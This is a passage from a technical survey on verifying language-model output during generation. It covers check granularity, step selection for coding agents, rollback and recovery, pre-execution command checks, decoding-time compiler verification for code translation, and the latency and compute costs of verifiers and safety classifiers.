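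They also let g vary with the difficulty of the problem and the amount of computation available, choosing its values on a separate set of problems. With 64 generations per problem, this version solved 90.1 percent of MATH-500, compared with 87.0 percent for beam search, 87.6 percent for best-of-N and 89.2 percent for a tree search that keeps its candidates diverse. It used about half as much computation as each of them. The lead over the tree search is four or five problems, so the experiment is better evidence for the saving in computation than for the gain in accuracy.

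A developer can also use the computation saved by checking less often to run a better verifier. A 7-billion-parameter verifier that ran every two steps led to higher accuracy than a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that ran at every step when computation was plentiful, but the smaller one did better when computation was scarce.

### Whether finer checking is more accurate

*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) proposes a general theory of this choice, called GRACE. Its parameter runs in the opposite direction, from 0 for a check of the finished solution to 1 for a check of every step. Finer checks use more compute, so a fixed budget allows fewer candidate solutions, but GRACE assumes that finer checks are more accurate. It predicts that they are the better choice when the budget is large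 or the problem is hard.

GRACE's theory depends on the assumption that finer checks increase accuracy. If they don't, nothing offsets the loss of candidates, and checking only finished solutions is always best. The assumption is plausible when a verifier examines the steps of a finished solution, because this gives it more verdicts to combine. It is less plausible during generation, because early scores predicted the final result less well than later ones in Cinquin and colleagues' experiments.

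GRACE's results on MATH-500 also contradict part of its prediction. The table compares best-of-N, which scored finished solutions, with beam search, which scored steps.

| Problems and number of candidates | Finished solutions scored | Steps scored |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, 4 candidates | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| Easy, 32 candidates | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| Hard, 4 candidates | 41.2% | 43.8% |
| Hard, 32 candidates | 55.4% | 63.1% |

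Krasniqi and colleagues write that step scoring does better than the other method at the high budget on both easy and hard problems, but it scored 2.3 points lower on the easy ones. Which method did better depended on difficulty and didn't change with the budget. The two methods also used different scorers, so the figures don't isolate the effect of finer checking.

The mathematics has more serious problems. With N candidates that are each correct with probability δ, and a probability S that the verifier picks out a correct one, GRACE gives the chance of a correct final answer as

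$$F = 1-(1-\delta)^N(1-S)$$

If two independent candidates each have a 10 percent chance of being correct, at least one is correct only 19 percent of the time, and no verifier can do better than that. Yet with S at 90 percent, the formula gives 92 percent. Krasniqi and colleagues also call δ the "difficulty" of a problem, although a higher δ makes a problem easier. Under their theorem, the budget at which finer checks become worthwhile falls as δ rises. By their definition of δ, finer checks would then become worthwhile at a smaller budget for easy problems than for hard ones, which is the opposite of what they conclude.

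GRACE's adaptive method also generates complete solutions before it scores them. It adjusts how finely it checks finished work, so it offers little guidance on when to interrupt a model.

### Selecting the risky steps of a coding agent

A developer seldom knows in advance how likely each step is to be wrong. A check that uses few resources can supply an estimate, so that the system runs a more demanding one only where it may be needed. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses an undemanding but unreliable check to accept some outputs, reject others and send the rest to a reliable but more demanding one, such as inspection by a user. In tests on mathematics and tasks with a series of decisions, the results were about as reliable as when every output went to the more demanding check, and the method used far fewer resources.

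*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that repair software. Before each action, such as reading a file, editing code or running a test, a small model with 4 billion parameters scores the proposed action. If the score is high enough, the agent goes ahead. If not, the agent's own model proposes alternatives, the small model scores them all, and the agent takes the action with the highest score.

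The team trained the small model on 30,000 scored actions. They started from successful runs by two leading models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and sampled different actions at each step from weaker and stronger models. They then carried out these actions, and GPT-5.6 scored them using the results. Before the agent takes an action, the small model has to predict how useful that action will be.

Ideally, the system would compare alternatives at the steps where doing so brings the largest gain:

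$$\Delta_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a \in A_t} Q(h_t,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Q(h_t,a)\right]$$

Here h_t is the history up to step t, A_t is the set of proposed actions, and Q is the chance of solving the task after taking action a. If three proposals would lead to success 20, 70 and 75 percent of the time, picking one at random gives 55 percent and picking the best gives 75, a gain of 20 points. If all three would lead to success 20 percent of the time, comparing them brings no gain, however risky the step is. Q is unknown while the agent is working, so the system uses the small model's score instead.

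Zou and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with two models as the agent. Costs are multiples of the cost without checks, and the figures after ± show the variation between runs.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Choice among three finished runs | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 | 74.30% ± 0.58 | 4.19 |
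| Every step, agent's own model | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
| Every step, untrained small model | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 72.53% ± 0.70 | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, untrained small model | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20 | 73.60% ± 0.35 | 1.17 |
| Selected steps, best trained version | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13 |

The best trained version compared alternatives at 3.43 percent of steps with MiniMax and 3.59 percent with DeepSeek. With MiniMax, it solved about nine more tasks out of 500 than the agent without checks, a gain only slightly larger than the variation between unchecked runs. The team also chose MiniMax's score threshold using 202 of the same tasks, which may have favoured the method. The DeepSeek result is stronger evidence because the gain was similar, the unchecked runs varied less, and the team did not train the small model on DeepSeek's actions or tune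 the threshold separately for each version.

With MiniMax, selecting which steps to check mainly saved money. It raised the untrained small model's result by only 0.5 points compared with checking every step, but cut the cost from 2.26 to 1.20. Training the small model added another 0.3 points and reduced the share of steps at which the agent had to consider alternatives from 12.61 to 3.43 percent.

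The cost figures treat the small model as free. A model of this size costs little to run compared with a large one, but the true cost is still higher than 1.09, because the small model scores every proposed action, about 46 per task with MiniMax, and the best version needs two calls per score. The 3.43 percent covers only the steps at which the system went on to compare alternatives.

Choosing among finished runs did poorly with MiniMax because the verifier rarely picked the best run. At least one of the three runs succeeded on 82.20 percent of tasks, so a perfect verifier could have gained 6.7 points, but using the agent's own model as the verifier gained only 0.4. With DeepSeek, choosing among finished runs did as well as checking selected steps but cost nearly four times as much. The experiment therefore shows that selective checks are cheaper, but not that they would beat a final choice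 made by an accurate verifier.

Checking every step made runs shorter but hardly changed the number of solved tasks. When MiniMax judged its own proposals, the average run fell from 46.4 to 38.5 actions. Zou and colleagues estimate that runs would have to be 66 percent shorter to offset the resources the checks use, and the largest reduction they observed was 19 percent.

More checks sometimes lowered accuracy. On the 202 tasks, one trained version solved 72.28 percent when it compared alternatives at 0.47 percent of steps, but only 67.16 percent when it did so at every step. The agent without checks solved 68.48 percent, although its results varied by about 3.5 points between runs. Checking every step may lower accuracy because the small verifier learned from clearly different actions, whereas the agent's proposals for a single step often differ so slightly that the verifier can easily choose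 the wrong one.

### Errors near the end

In a pilot experiment, Zou and colleagues compared simpler ways to select steps. MiniMax chose among five of its own proposals, and another model identified which phase of the work the agent was in. The cost of identifying the phase is not included.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
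| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| While exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| While fixing the problem | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| While testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| While finishing up | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checks in the finishing phase, about two per task, did better than checks at every fifth step. The difference is eight tasks out of 500, and each checked result comes from a single run, so it could be chance. The result is still plausible, because near the end the agent decides whether its work is ready to submit, and no later step can correct a wrong decision.

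The pilot also showed that checks can disrupt an agent's work. In one version, MiniMax was told that a verifier would choose among its proposals and that it should vary them. It then solved only about 70 percent of tasks. Its work differed most from normal at the point where it usually moves from exploring the code to fixing it.

Fault injection gives more direct evidence about which steps matter. Engineers deliberately cause a fault in one part of a system and see how far the damage spreads. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sherlock* with workflows in which language models handle separate subtasks and pass on their results. They ran each workflow normally, then introduced a fault at one step, reran all the later steps and measured how much worse the final result was. A step's vulnerability is the average decline over many faults.

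The faults imitated problems that earlier research had found in multi-agent systems and occurred in similar proportions. In about 53 percent of cases, the team replaced a step's output with a faulty one. In 29 percent, they changed the step's instructions, and in 19 percent, they removed some or all of the information it had received from earlier steps. They minimized random variation in the models' answers so that most of the change in the result would come from the fault.

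Across more than 100 workflows and 15,000 runs, final steps were the most vulnerable, followed by first steps. Steps in the middle mattered least, because later steps often corrected their errors. Steps that combined results from several others were more vulnerable than those with a single input, but the number of later steps that used a step's result had little effect on its vulnerability.

Ro and colleagues therefore check the final step, then the first step, then the middle steps with the most inputs, until the budget runs out. With the same verifiers and budget, this order led to higher accuracy than spacing checks evenly or placing them at random. The complete system raised accuracy by an average of 18.3 percent compared with no checks, but only part of that gain came from placement, because the system also chose a suitable kind of verifier for each step.

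Vulnerability corresponds to H in the break-even rule and leaves out p, the chance that a step goes wrong. A developer who relied on vulnerability alone could use up the available checks on steps that rarely fail, like most of the moves in Pushkin and Abbé's puzzle. Ranking steps by vulnerability multiplied by measured error rate would be better.

Middle steps may also seem less vulnerable partly because of how the tests were done. Models recover more easily from inserted errors than from their own, so natural errors in the middle of a workflow could do more damage than these tests suggest. The tests also count only the final result. In the company report, readers see every sentence, so a wrong figure in sentence 5 does harm even if the conclusion is correct. Later steps can correct an error only if they have the right information, which the later agents in Singh and Pawar's chain lacked.

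### Every five steps or only at the end

*Let's Think in Two Steps* compares regular checks with end checks on two sets of computer tasks. OSWorld uses ordinary desktop programs, and VisualWebArena uses websites such as online shops. In both conditions, an agent that failed a check received feedback and could continue, which makes the comparison fairer than one in which the end check can only reject the result.

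The experiment used two versions of the verifier. The ordinary one read the actions and screenshots, then judged the agent's progress. The improved one described how someone would normally complete such a task before it saw what the agent had done. This made it less likely to approve faulty work. On VisualWebArena, it recognised 71 percent of failed runs, compared with 47 percent for the ordinary verifier.

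| Verifier and timing | OSWorld: tasks completed | VisualWebArena: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 21.7% | 45.0% |
| Ordinary, at the end | 23.4% | 46.1% |
| Ordinary, every five steps | 24.3% | 46.9% |
| Improved, at the end | 24.9% | 54.0% |
| Improved, every five steps | 26.5% | 54.9% |

Regular checks did better in all four comparisons, but only by 0.8 to 1.6 points. The quality of the verifier mattered much more on VisualWebArena, where the improved version added about 8 points whichever timing was used. Many of the tasks there were also short. In a related test, more than half of the runs ended within five steps, which would have left little room for an earlier check.

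Which timing worked better depended on the application. With the improved verifier, regular checks completed more tasks in six of the ten OSWorld categories, including email, where they raised the success rate from 36 to 47 percent. End checks did better in three, including presentations, where the success rate was 35 percent, against 29 percent with regular checks. Some categories contain few tasks, so part of this variation is probably due to chance.

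Regular checks help on OSWorld, possibly because some actions are hard to reverse. The agent sometimes opened irrelevant programs or deleted files and then failed to recover. A check at the end may detect that a file is missing, but the feedback may come too late to help the agent.

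## Going back after a failed check

Finding an error improves an output only if the system can repair the error. If a verifier detects a share d of errors and repair succeeds for a share r of those, the system removes d × r of all errors. A verifier that catches 90 percent of errors removes only 18 percent if one repair in five works, which is less than the 40 percent removed by a verifier that catches half of them when four repairs in five work. In Singh and Pawar's chain of agents, the end check caught errors after the last agent had finished, so r was zero.

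A system that goes back has to decide how much text to discard and what to change so that the model doesn't repeat its mistake. Engineers have studied both decisions since the 1970s, first for ordinary software.

### Recovery blocks

A recovery block is a piece of software that contains several methods for doing the same job and an acceptance test for the result. It saves the program's state, runs the preferred method and applies the test. If the result fails, it restores the saved state and tries the next method. If every method fails, it reports an error to the surrounding program. For example, a recovery block could calculate a square root with a fast method, square the result to see whether it matches the original number, and switch to a slower method if it doesn't.

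Randell and Xu (2025) trace recovery blocks to a 1975 paper from their research group in Newcastle. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, reprinted as Randell (1978), aims to handle mistakes left in a program's design as well as hardware faults. Running a badly designed program again usually gives the same wrong result, so a recovery block switches to a different method.

A language model can write something different on a second attempt because it chooses tokens at random. But if it misreads a scanned page, it may write the same wrong figure, such as €42 million, every time. Retrying with an error message, a better copy of the page or a different model is closer to a recovery block, which switches to an alternative method when a check fails.

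Shrivastava and Akinpelu, in *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks*, point out that a shared acceptance test can't require more than the weakest alternative delivers. Suppose a model that can't confirm the operating costs may refer readers to the accounts instead of giving a figure. The acceptance test then has to allow reports without the figure, so the model could also leave it out on the first attempt. Shrivastava and Akinpelu solve this by giving the preferred method its own stricter test. Such a test might have prevented some of the gaps in Singh and Pawar's reports, where agents removed a wrong figure without adding the right one.

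### How one rollback can force others

When one model writes one text, the controller can go back by discarding everything after a checkpoint. Going back is harder when several agents exchange messages. If an agent returns to a point before it sent a message, the recipient's work still depends on that message. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, explains that the recipient must then go back too, and that these rollbacks can spread until all the work is lost. Engineers call this the domino effect, a term that Randell and Xu also trace to the 1975 paper.

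Suppose that a researcher agent and a writer agent prepare the company report and save checkpoints independently:

1. The researcher sends the cost figure. The writer receives it and saves a checkpoint.
2. The writer asks why costs rose. The researcher receives the question and saves a checkpoint.
3. The researcher sends an explanation. The writer receives it and saves another checkpoint.

A check then finds that the explanation is wrong. The researcher returns to its checkpoint from step 2, and the writer has to return to its checkpoint from step 1, which doesn't contain the explanation. At that point the writer had not yet asked its question, but the researcher's checkpoint contains the question. The researcher therefore has to go back to the beginning, before it sent the cost figure, and so does the writer, even though the agents had saved three checkpoints between them.

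Agents can avoid this by coordinating their checkpoints. Randell and Xu describe "conversations" in which interacting processes recover together, and the group finishes only when its members have passed their acceptance tests. A system can also log messages and replay them after a rollback, so the writer in the example would not need to ask its question again. But replay also reproduces wrong messages, so a system that is correcting content has to decide which messages to keep.

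Randell (2004) notes in *Facing Up to Faults* that whether the domino effect can happen depends on how well a system validates its messages. If a reliable verifier has confirmed the cost figure before the researcher sends it, the writer can keep the figure even if the researcher later goes back. The writer can't safely keep it if the verifier misses errors.

### Text that has already reached the reader

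A rollback can't undo an output that has left the system. Elnozahy and colleagues give the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't take back money from a customer. Before releasing an output, a system therefore has to make sure it will never need to undo the work that produced that output. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output-commit problem and cite a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini for it. Under the rule in the patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a message may leave the system once the system has logged every earlier message that contributed to it.

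A sentence is safe to release only if it and everything it depends on have passed checks that later text can't overturn. This rule is stricter than requiring a log, which protects against crashes by letting the system rebuild its earlier state but doesn't correct errors in the text. Even a perfect log of the company report would restore the wrong figure of €42 million.

If the verifier looks up each figure in the accounts, the system can release a sentence as soon as its figures pass. If the verifier checks only whether the figures agree with one another, sentence 2 can pass several checks and then turn out to conflict with a profit figure in sentence 8. In that case, the system should hold back the whole report until it is finished. Saving a prefix as a checkpoint therefore doesn't make it safe to show to a reader.

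*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes monitors that only report violations, monitors that act after a violation to limit the damage, and monitors that prevent violations by blocking or adding actions. Showing each sentence immediately and correcting it later limits the damage, though a reader may already have forwarded a wrong figure. Holding text back until it passes the check prevents this but makes the reader wait. Cassar writes that a preventive monitor should be sound, meaning that it always enforces its rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't interfere with correct behaviour. A verifier that misses errors or blocks correct text doesn't meet both requirements.

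### Checking an agent's action before it runs

The output-commit problem is more serious for agents, which can delete files or send money. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) divides the results of agents' actions into success, clean failure and silent failure. In a clean failure, nothing happens and the agent gets an error message, so it can try again. In a silent failure, the action has the wrong effect but produces no error message, so nothing prompts the agent to go back. Althoubi therefore checks actions before they run.

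One of Althoubi's verifiers checks shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. It tests whether the command is grammatical, whether the program it calls exists, and whether that program has the requested options. On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, the verifier caught 95.8 percent of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 percent of valid ones. The grammar and existence tests caught half of the invalid commands. All the false alarms came from the options test, which sometimes failed to find a real option in a program's help text. When the verifier returned "undecided" for one ambiguous type of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0 percent and the verifier missed no additional errors.

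Althoubi recommends blocking commands that fail the grammar or existence tests, and only warning the agent about doubtful options. This suits actions for which false alarms and misses have very different consequences. Blocking a valid command makes the agent try again, whereas allowing a wrong one may do permanent damage.

The 95.8 percent probably overstates how many of an agent's own mistakes the verifier would catch. Althoubi created the invalid commands by altering valid ones, then used essentially the same tests as the verifier to confirm that they were invalid. The verifier would also allow a valid command that deletes the wrong folder, because it doesn't judge whether the intended action is right. A system that handles refunds would also need a rule about who is entitled to one, like the rules that Bhat and colleagues' interwhen applies before allowing a change to a customer's account.

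### Decoding Time Verification

A draft program that nobody has run or released is easy to discard, so a system can go back as often as its budget allows. Zhou and colleagues use this in the code translation method from *Verifiers in the Loop*, which they call Decoding Time Verification (DTV). It works as follows:

1. The model writes until it reaches a structural boundary, such as the end of a statement.
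2. The controller makes a temporary copy of the prefix and adds what the compiler needs to read it as a complete program, such as closing brackets.
3. The compiler checks the copy. The controller ignores certain errors that later text might resolve, such as a reference to a function that the model hasn't written yet.
4. If no other errors remain, the controller saves the prefix as a checkpoint and the model continues.
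5. If the check fails, the controller returns to the last checkpoint and adds the compiler's error message to the model's context. The model then tries again.
6. If the same error keeps returning, the controller goes back further, to the start of the surrounding block or function. It can also ask the model for a small patch instead of a new continuation.
7. If the error still persists after a fixed number of failures, the controller ends the attempt, and the model starts a new program with the remaining error messages in its prompt.

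Zhou and colleagues intend every saved prefix to be completable. If the temporary copy compiles without errors, the prefix is completable in the sense that adding a few brackets produces a valid program. But that program may contain only half of the original. To translate the other half, the model may have to change something the controller has already saved, so step 6 allows going back past a checkpoint.

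For comparison, the team had the same models write complete programs. After each failed compilation, the model wrote a new version with the error messages in its prompt. Both methods could generate up to 16 times as many tokens as the source program contained, and discarded text counted toward this limit. The table gives the share of programs that passed the final checks.

| Model and task | Programs | Checks on complete programs | DTV |
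|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, C to Rust | 300 | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, JavaScript to TypeScript | 150 | 33.3% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, C to Rust | 100 | 92.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, JavaScript to TypeScript | 100 | 57.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, C to Rust | 200 | 93.5% | 86.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, JavaScript to TypeScript | 100 | 50.0% | 58.0% |

With Qwen3-4B, DTV also used 26 percent fewer tokens when translating C to Rust and 12 percent fewer when translating JavaScript to TypeScript. This is better evidence for early checks than most comparisons, because both methods had the same token budget and used compiler messages to guide repairs. But they also differed in how much text the model rewrote after a failure.

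DTV used fewer tokens but was not always faster. When translating C to Rust, it took an average of 193 seconds per program, compared with 245 for checks on complete programs. When translating JavaScript to TypeScript, it took 1,091 seconds, compared with 589. DTV made about 260 checks per TypeScript program at roughly 1.8 seconds each, which accounts for nearly all of the extra time. A check of Rust code took 0.05 seconds.

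Gemma's result on C to Rust is the exception. DTV was up to 10.5 percentage points ahead at small budgets, but the other method overtook it at about seven tokens per source token. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the high success rate of checks on complete programs, which left few failures for DTV to fix. The high success rate can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-30B had a similar rate and still did better with DTV. It also doesn't explain why DTV failed on 19 programs that the other method solved. The team tuned the rules for going back on a small sample of C programs and used them unchanged for every model, so the rules may have suited Gemma less well.

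### Which parts of the method help

Zhou and colleagues removed one part at a time and reran Qwen3-4B on 100 C programs to measure each part's effect. The model could still start a new program after a failed attempt in every version.

| Version | Compiled on the first attempt | Compiled within the budget | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44% | 85% | 3,580 |
| No error messages during an attempt | 21% | 74% | 4,138 |
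| Never goes back further than the last checkpoint | 44% | 79% | 3,623 |
| Ends the attempt at the first failed check | 14% | 70% | 4,417 |

The version that ends the attempt at the first failed check finds errors just as early as the full method but can't return to a checkpoint. It averaged 13.5 attempts per program, compared with 3.1 for the full method. Its final success rate was no better than that of checks on complete programs, which reached 76 percent on a larger set that included these 100. Early detection therefore helped little unless the model could keep the correct part of its work.

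Error messages also made a clear difference. Going back further than the last checkpoint added six percentage points to the share of programs solved, but with only 100 programs this could be chance. Of the 20 programs that only one version solved, the full method solved 13 and the version limited to the last checkpoint solved seven.

### When the cause is far from the symptom

The compiler reports some errors on a later line than the one that has to change. In Rust, passing a value to a function can transfer ownership, so the calling code can no longer use the value. Suppose a translation calls `consume(message)` and later needs to print the message. The call compiles, so the controller saves it. When the model writes the print statement, the compiler reports an error, but rewriting that statement can't make the message available again. The model has to go back and change the earlier call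 to `consume(message.clone())`, which passes a copy.

In one of Zhou and colleagues' runs, the model had declared a variable unchangeable and later tried to change it. The full method failed three times at the later statement, went back to the start of the block and finished after 652 tokens. The version that could return only to the last checkpoint used up its budget of 3,600 tokens. In another run, the full method went back further, discarded everything it had written and never recovered, while the restricted version succeeded after fixing a single statement.

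To see how distance affects repair, the team looked at programs that failed when the model wrote them without checks. When the model rewrote a failed program, the lines it changed roughly indicated where the cause was. The table shows how often a single attempt with DTV solved the same problems.

| Lines that the model changed in its rewrite | C to Rust | JavaScript to TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Only lines with a reported error | 6 of 12 (50.0%) | 17 of 58 (29.3%) |
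| Some lines with a reported error and some without | 73 of 168 (43.5%) | 8 of 67 (11.9%) |
| Only lines without a reported error | 8 of 27 (29.6%) | 0 of 2 |

Success rates fell as the changes moved away from the reported errors. The difference between 6 of 12 and 8 of 27 could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 29.3 to 11.9 percent on TypeScript is firmer evidence. Also, the lines a model changes are not always the ones that caused the error.

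A system could look for the cause of an error at the point where the model was least certain. ROCODE, an earlier method for correcting code during generation, does this when an error keeps returning. Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on 45 programs whose eventual correction included a line before the reported error. Going back to the statement with the most uncertain token would have reached that line in 17 cases, but not gone back far enough in the other 28. A model can be confident when it makes the original mistake and become uncertain only later, when the mistake causes problems.

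### Programs that compile but do not work

DTV increased the number of programs that compiled but not the number that behaved correctly. The team ran each translated Rust program on test inputs and compared its output with that of the original C program. Of 300 translations by Qwen3-4B, 8.3 percent compiled and passed every test with DTV, compared with 9.3 percent when the compiler checked only complete programs. The difference of three programs is not statistically significant.

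DTV used only the compiler to check Rust programs during generation. A compiler can detect that a program adds a number to a piece of text, but not that it adds the wrong two numbers. With Gemma, checking complete programs produced 15 more programs that compiled than DTV did, but both methods produced 30 that passed every test.

DTV may have made some errors harder to notice. With Qwen3-4B, 221 programs generated with DTV compiled but failed at least one test, compared with 189 for the other method. Unlike a failure to compile, wrong answers can go unnoticed if nobody tests the program's behaviour.

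### Blind retries, feedback and local edits

A blind retry gives the model no information about what went wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B's first attempt compiled for 15.5 percent of C programs, and 32 attempts solved 44.5 percent. If every attempt at every program had an independent 15.5 percent chance of success, 32 attempts would have solved 99.5 percent. For JavaScript to TypeScript, the success rate was 7 percent with either one attempt or 32. Some programs were much harder than others for this model, and it kept making the same kinds of mistake.

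The table compares blind retries with methods that use error messages, on 200 C programs and 100 JavaScript programs. S* generates eight programs in parallel and revises each using compiler messages.

| Method | C to Rust: solved | Average tokens | JavaScript to TypeScript: solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.5% | 737 | 7% | 1,186 |
| Eight blind attempts | 36.5% | 5,154 | 7% | 9,509 |
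| 32 blind attempts | 44.5% | 17,866 | 7% | 37,664 |
| S* | 75.5% | 16,563 | 33% | 27,388 |
| Complete programs, rewritten with error messages | 76.0% | 5,266 | 37% | 15,105 |
| DTV | 84.5% | 3,489 | 50% | 13,815 |

Giving the model error messages helped more than checking its output early. The model solved 76.0 percent of the C programming tasks when it rewrote complete programs using error messages, compared with 36.5 percent when it made eight attempts without feedback, which used about as many tokens. Checking during generation and allowing rollback added another 8.5 percentage points. A developer who relies on retries without feedback could therefore get most of the improvement by checking finished programs and giving the model the error messages.

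Feedback also helps after a rollback. Zhou and colleagues took 81 failures during generation and had the model retry each from the same checkpoint in two ways. When the model saw the compiler's message, 44.4 percent of retries passed the next check. When the system instead used ROCODE's method, which makes the failed text less likely without telling the model what was wrong, 27.2 percent passed. An error message can point to the right continuation, while making one wrong continuation less likely still leaves many others. The test covered only the next check, so it doesn't show how many of the programs eventually compiled.

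A local edit changes only part of a finished draft. Once the company report is complete, returning to the end of sentence 1 would discard eleven sentences, eight of them correct. Local edits would change only sentences 2, 5 and 9. But the model has to find all three, or the report will contain both a cost figure of €24 million and the claim that costs rose by 110 percent from €20 million.

The edit also has to be made in the right place. Althoubi tested this separately from the quality of the correction, using 640 edits to Python files. After preparing an edit, Althoubi changed the file slightly, for example by adding a line or changing the indentation, and then applied the edit.

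| How the edit identifies the text to replace | Applied correctly | Applied wrongly without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

An edit that identifies a sentence by its number would overwrite the wrong one if the model had just added a sentence above it. If the edit quoted the old sentence instead, the system could still find it, or would reject the edit if the sentence had changed. Approximate matching worked well for single changes, but when an edit covered several places and quoted less text for each, 39.3 percent of edits went wrong without an error. Even with exact quotations, the system can change the wrong passage if the same words appear twice and it picks the first match, so Althoubi recommends refusing an edit whose target is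 ambiguous.

Zhou and colleagues did not compare DTV with local edits to complete programs. In their baseline, the model rewrote the whole program after every failure, even though about nine in ten of the C-to-Rust rewrites they analysed changed at most half the lines. Writing only the changed lines would probably have used far fewer tokens, and could have reduced or removed DTV's advantage in token use. They also describe Hydra, a 2026 system that checks C and C++ code during generation. Hydra used less time and fewer tokens than repairing finished code, but both approaches eventually removed nearly all the errors a compiler can detect.

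## What checking costs in time and computation

Checking during generation can take longer even when it saves tokens, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' translations from JavaScript to TypeScript. Monitor overhead, the extra resources that checking consumes, includes any time the user spends waiting, the extra tokens the model writes in response to feedback, the verifier's computation, the text discarded after a failed check, and the work of building the verifier. Reducing one of these often increases another.

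### Waiting for a verdict or writing on

A blocking verifier pauses the model until each check finishes. A parallel verifier runs while the model keeps writing, and the system goes back only if the check fails. Elimelech and colleagues compare parallel checking to a computer processor that predicts which instructions come next and starts running them before the prediction is confirmed.

Suppose a model writes the company report at 50 tokens per second, in sentences of 20 tokens, so each sentence takes 0.4 seconds. After sentence 2, which gives the wrong cost of €42 million, a verifier looks up the figure in the accounts.

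| Time after sentence 2 | Blocking, 0.3-second lookup | Parallel, 0.3-second lookup | Parallel, 1.5-second lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Model stops | Model starts sentence 3 | Model starts sentence 3 |
| 0.3 s | Fail: discard sentence 2 | Fail: discard sentence 2 and 15 later tokens | Model is still writing sentence 3 |
| 1.2 s | | | Model finishes sentence 5, with the false 110 percent |
| 1.5 s | | | Fail: discard sentence 2 and 75 later tokens |

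If a lookup takes 0.3 seconds, the model can start its correction at the same moment whether it pauses for the lookup or keeps writing. A parallel check wastes only the tokens written while it runs. Their number is the writing speed multiplied by the length of the check. If the model makes one error per 2,000 tokens, 15 wasted tokens per error add less than 1 percent to the total, and 75 add about 4 percent. False alarms waste tokens in the same way.

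When checks pass, the parallel method saves nearly all the waiting. Suppose a text has n pieces, each of which takes g seconds to write and c seconds to check, and the verifier handles one piece at a time. The delays are:

$$\text{blocking: } nc \qquad\qquad \text{parallel: } c + (n-1)\max(0,\; c-g)$$

Twelve correct sentences take 4.8 seconds to write. If the model pauses for a 0.3-second lookup after each sentence, checking adds 3.6 seconds. If it keeps writing during the lookups, checking adds only 0.3 seconds, for the last sentence. If each lookup takes 1.5 seconds, the verifier falls behind the model, and checking adds 13.6 seconds even when the model doesn't pause. Running several lookups at once would reduce this to 1.5 seconds but would need more computing capacity.

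Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, simulated these choices for a safety classifier, a verifier that looks for harmful content. The average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. One check at the end added 36 milliseconds, and 16 blocking checks added 576. Parallel checks added 36 milliseconds at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the model wrote a chunk in 31 milliseconds, slightly faster than the classifier could check it, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds, close to the 107 that the formula gives.

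These figures measure how long the response takes to finish, but readers also care how soon it starts to appear. At 20 tokens per second, a system that withholds the text until a final check shows nothing for eight seconds. SentGuard could show its first checked chunk after about half a second.

Parallel checks can also run at shorter intervals than the formula gives. The formula includes the computation each check uses, but a developer who cares only about waiting time can run checks as often as the verifier can complete them, which is every 15 tokens in the example with 0.3-second lookups.

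### Verifiers that share the model's hardware

The simulation assumes that the classifier doesn't slow down the model it checks. This is doubtful when both run on the same GPU, the type of processor that usually runs language models. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) ran a small model on an Nvidia B300 GPU and measured 2.15 milliseconds between tokens with one user, 2.41 with two and 6.35 with sixteen. They varied only the number of users, but a verifier that ran as another copy of the same model would add a similar load.

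The second user slowed the first by only 12 percent because a GPU serving one user spends much of its time fetching the model's weights (its learned numbers) from memory, and two users can share each fetch. A separate verifier model has its own weights, which the GPU must also fetch.

In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) compared three kinds of safety classifier for a language model serving one user. The first was a separate model of the same size. The second was a probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations. The third was their own method, ToRA, which runs a slightly modified second copy of the model's upper layers and fetches the shared weights only once. They set each classifier's threshold to flag at most 5 percent of safe responses in one dataset, then measured false alarms on a second dataset.

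| Classifier | Added time per token | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses flagged in the second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model | 84–89% | 84.7% | 8.6% |
| Probe | 1.2–1.7% | 71.8% | 4.8% |
| ToRA | 2.8–4.0% | 83.6% | 8.3% |

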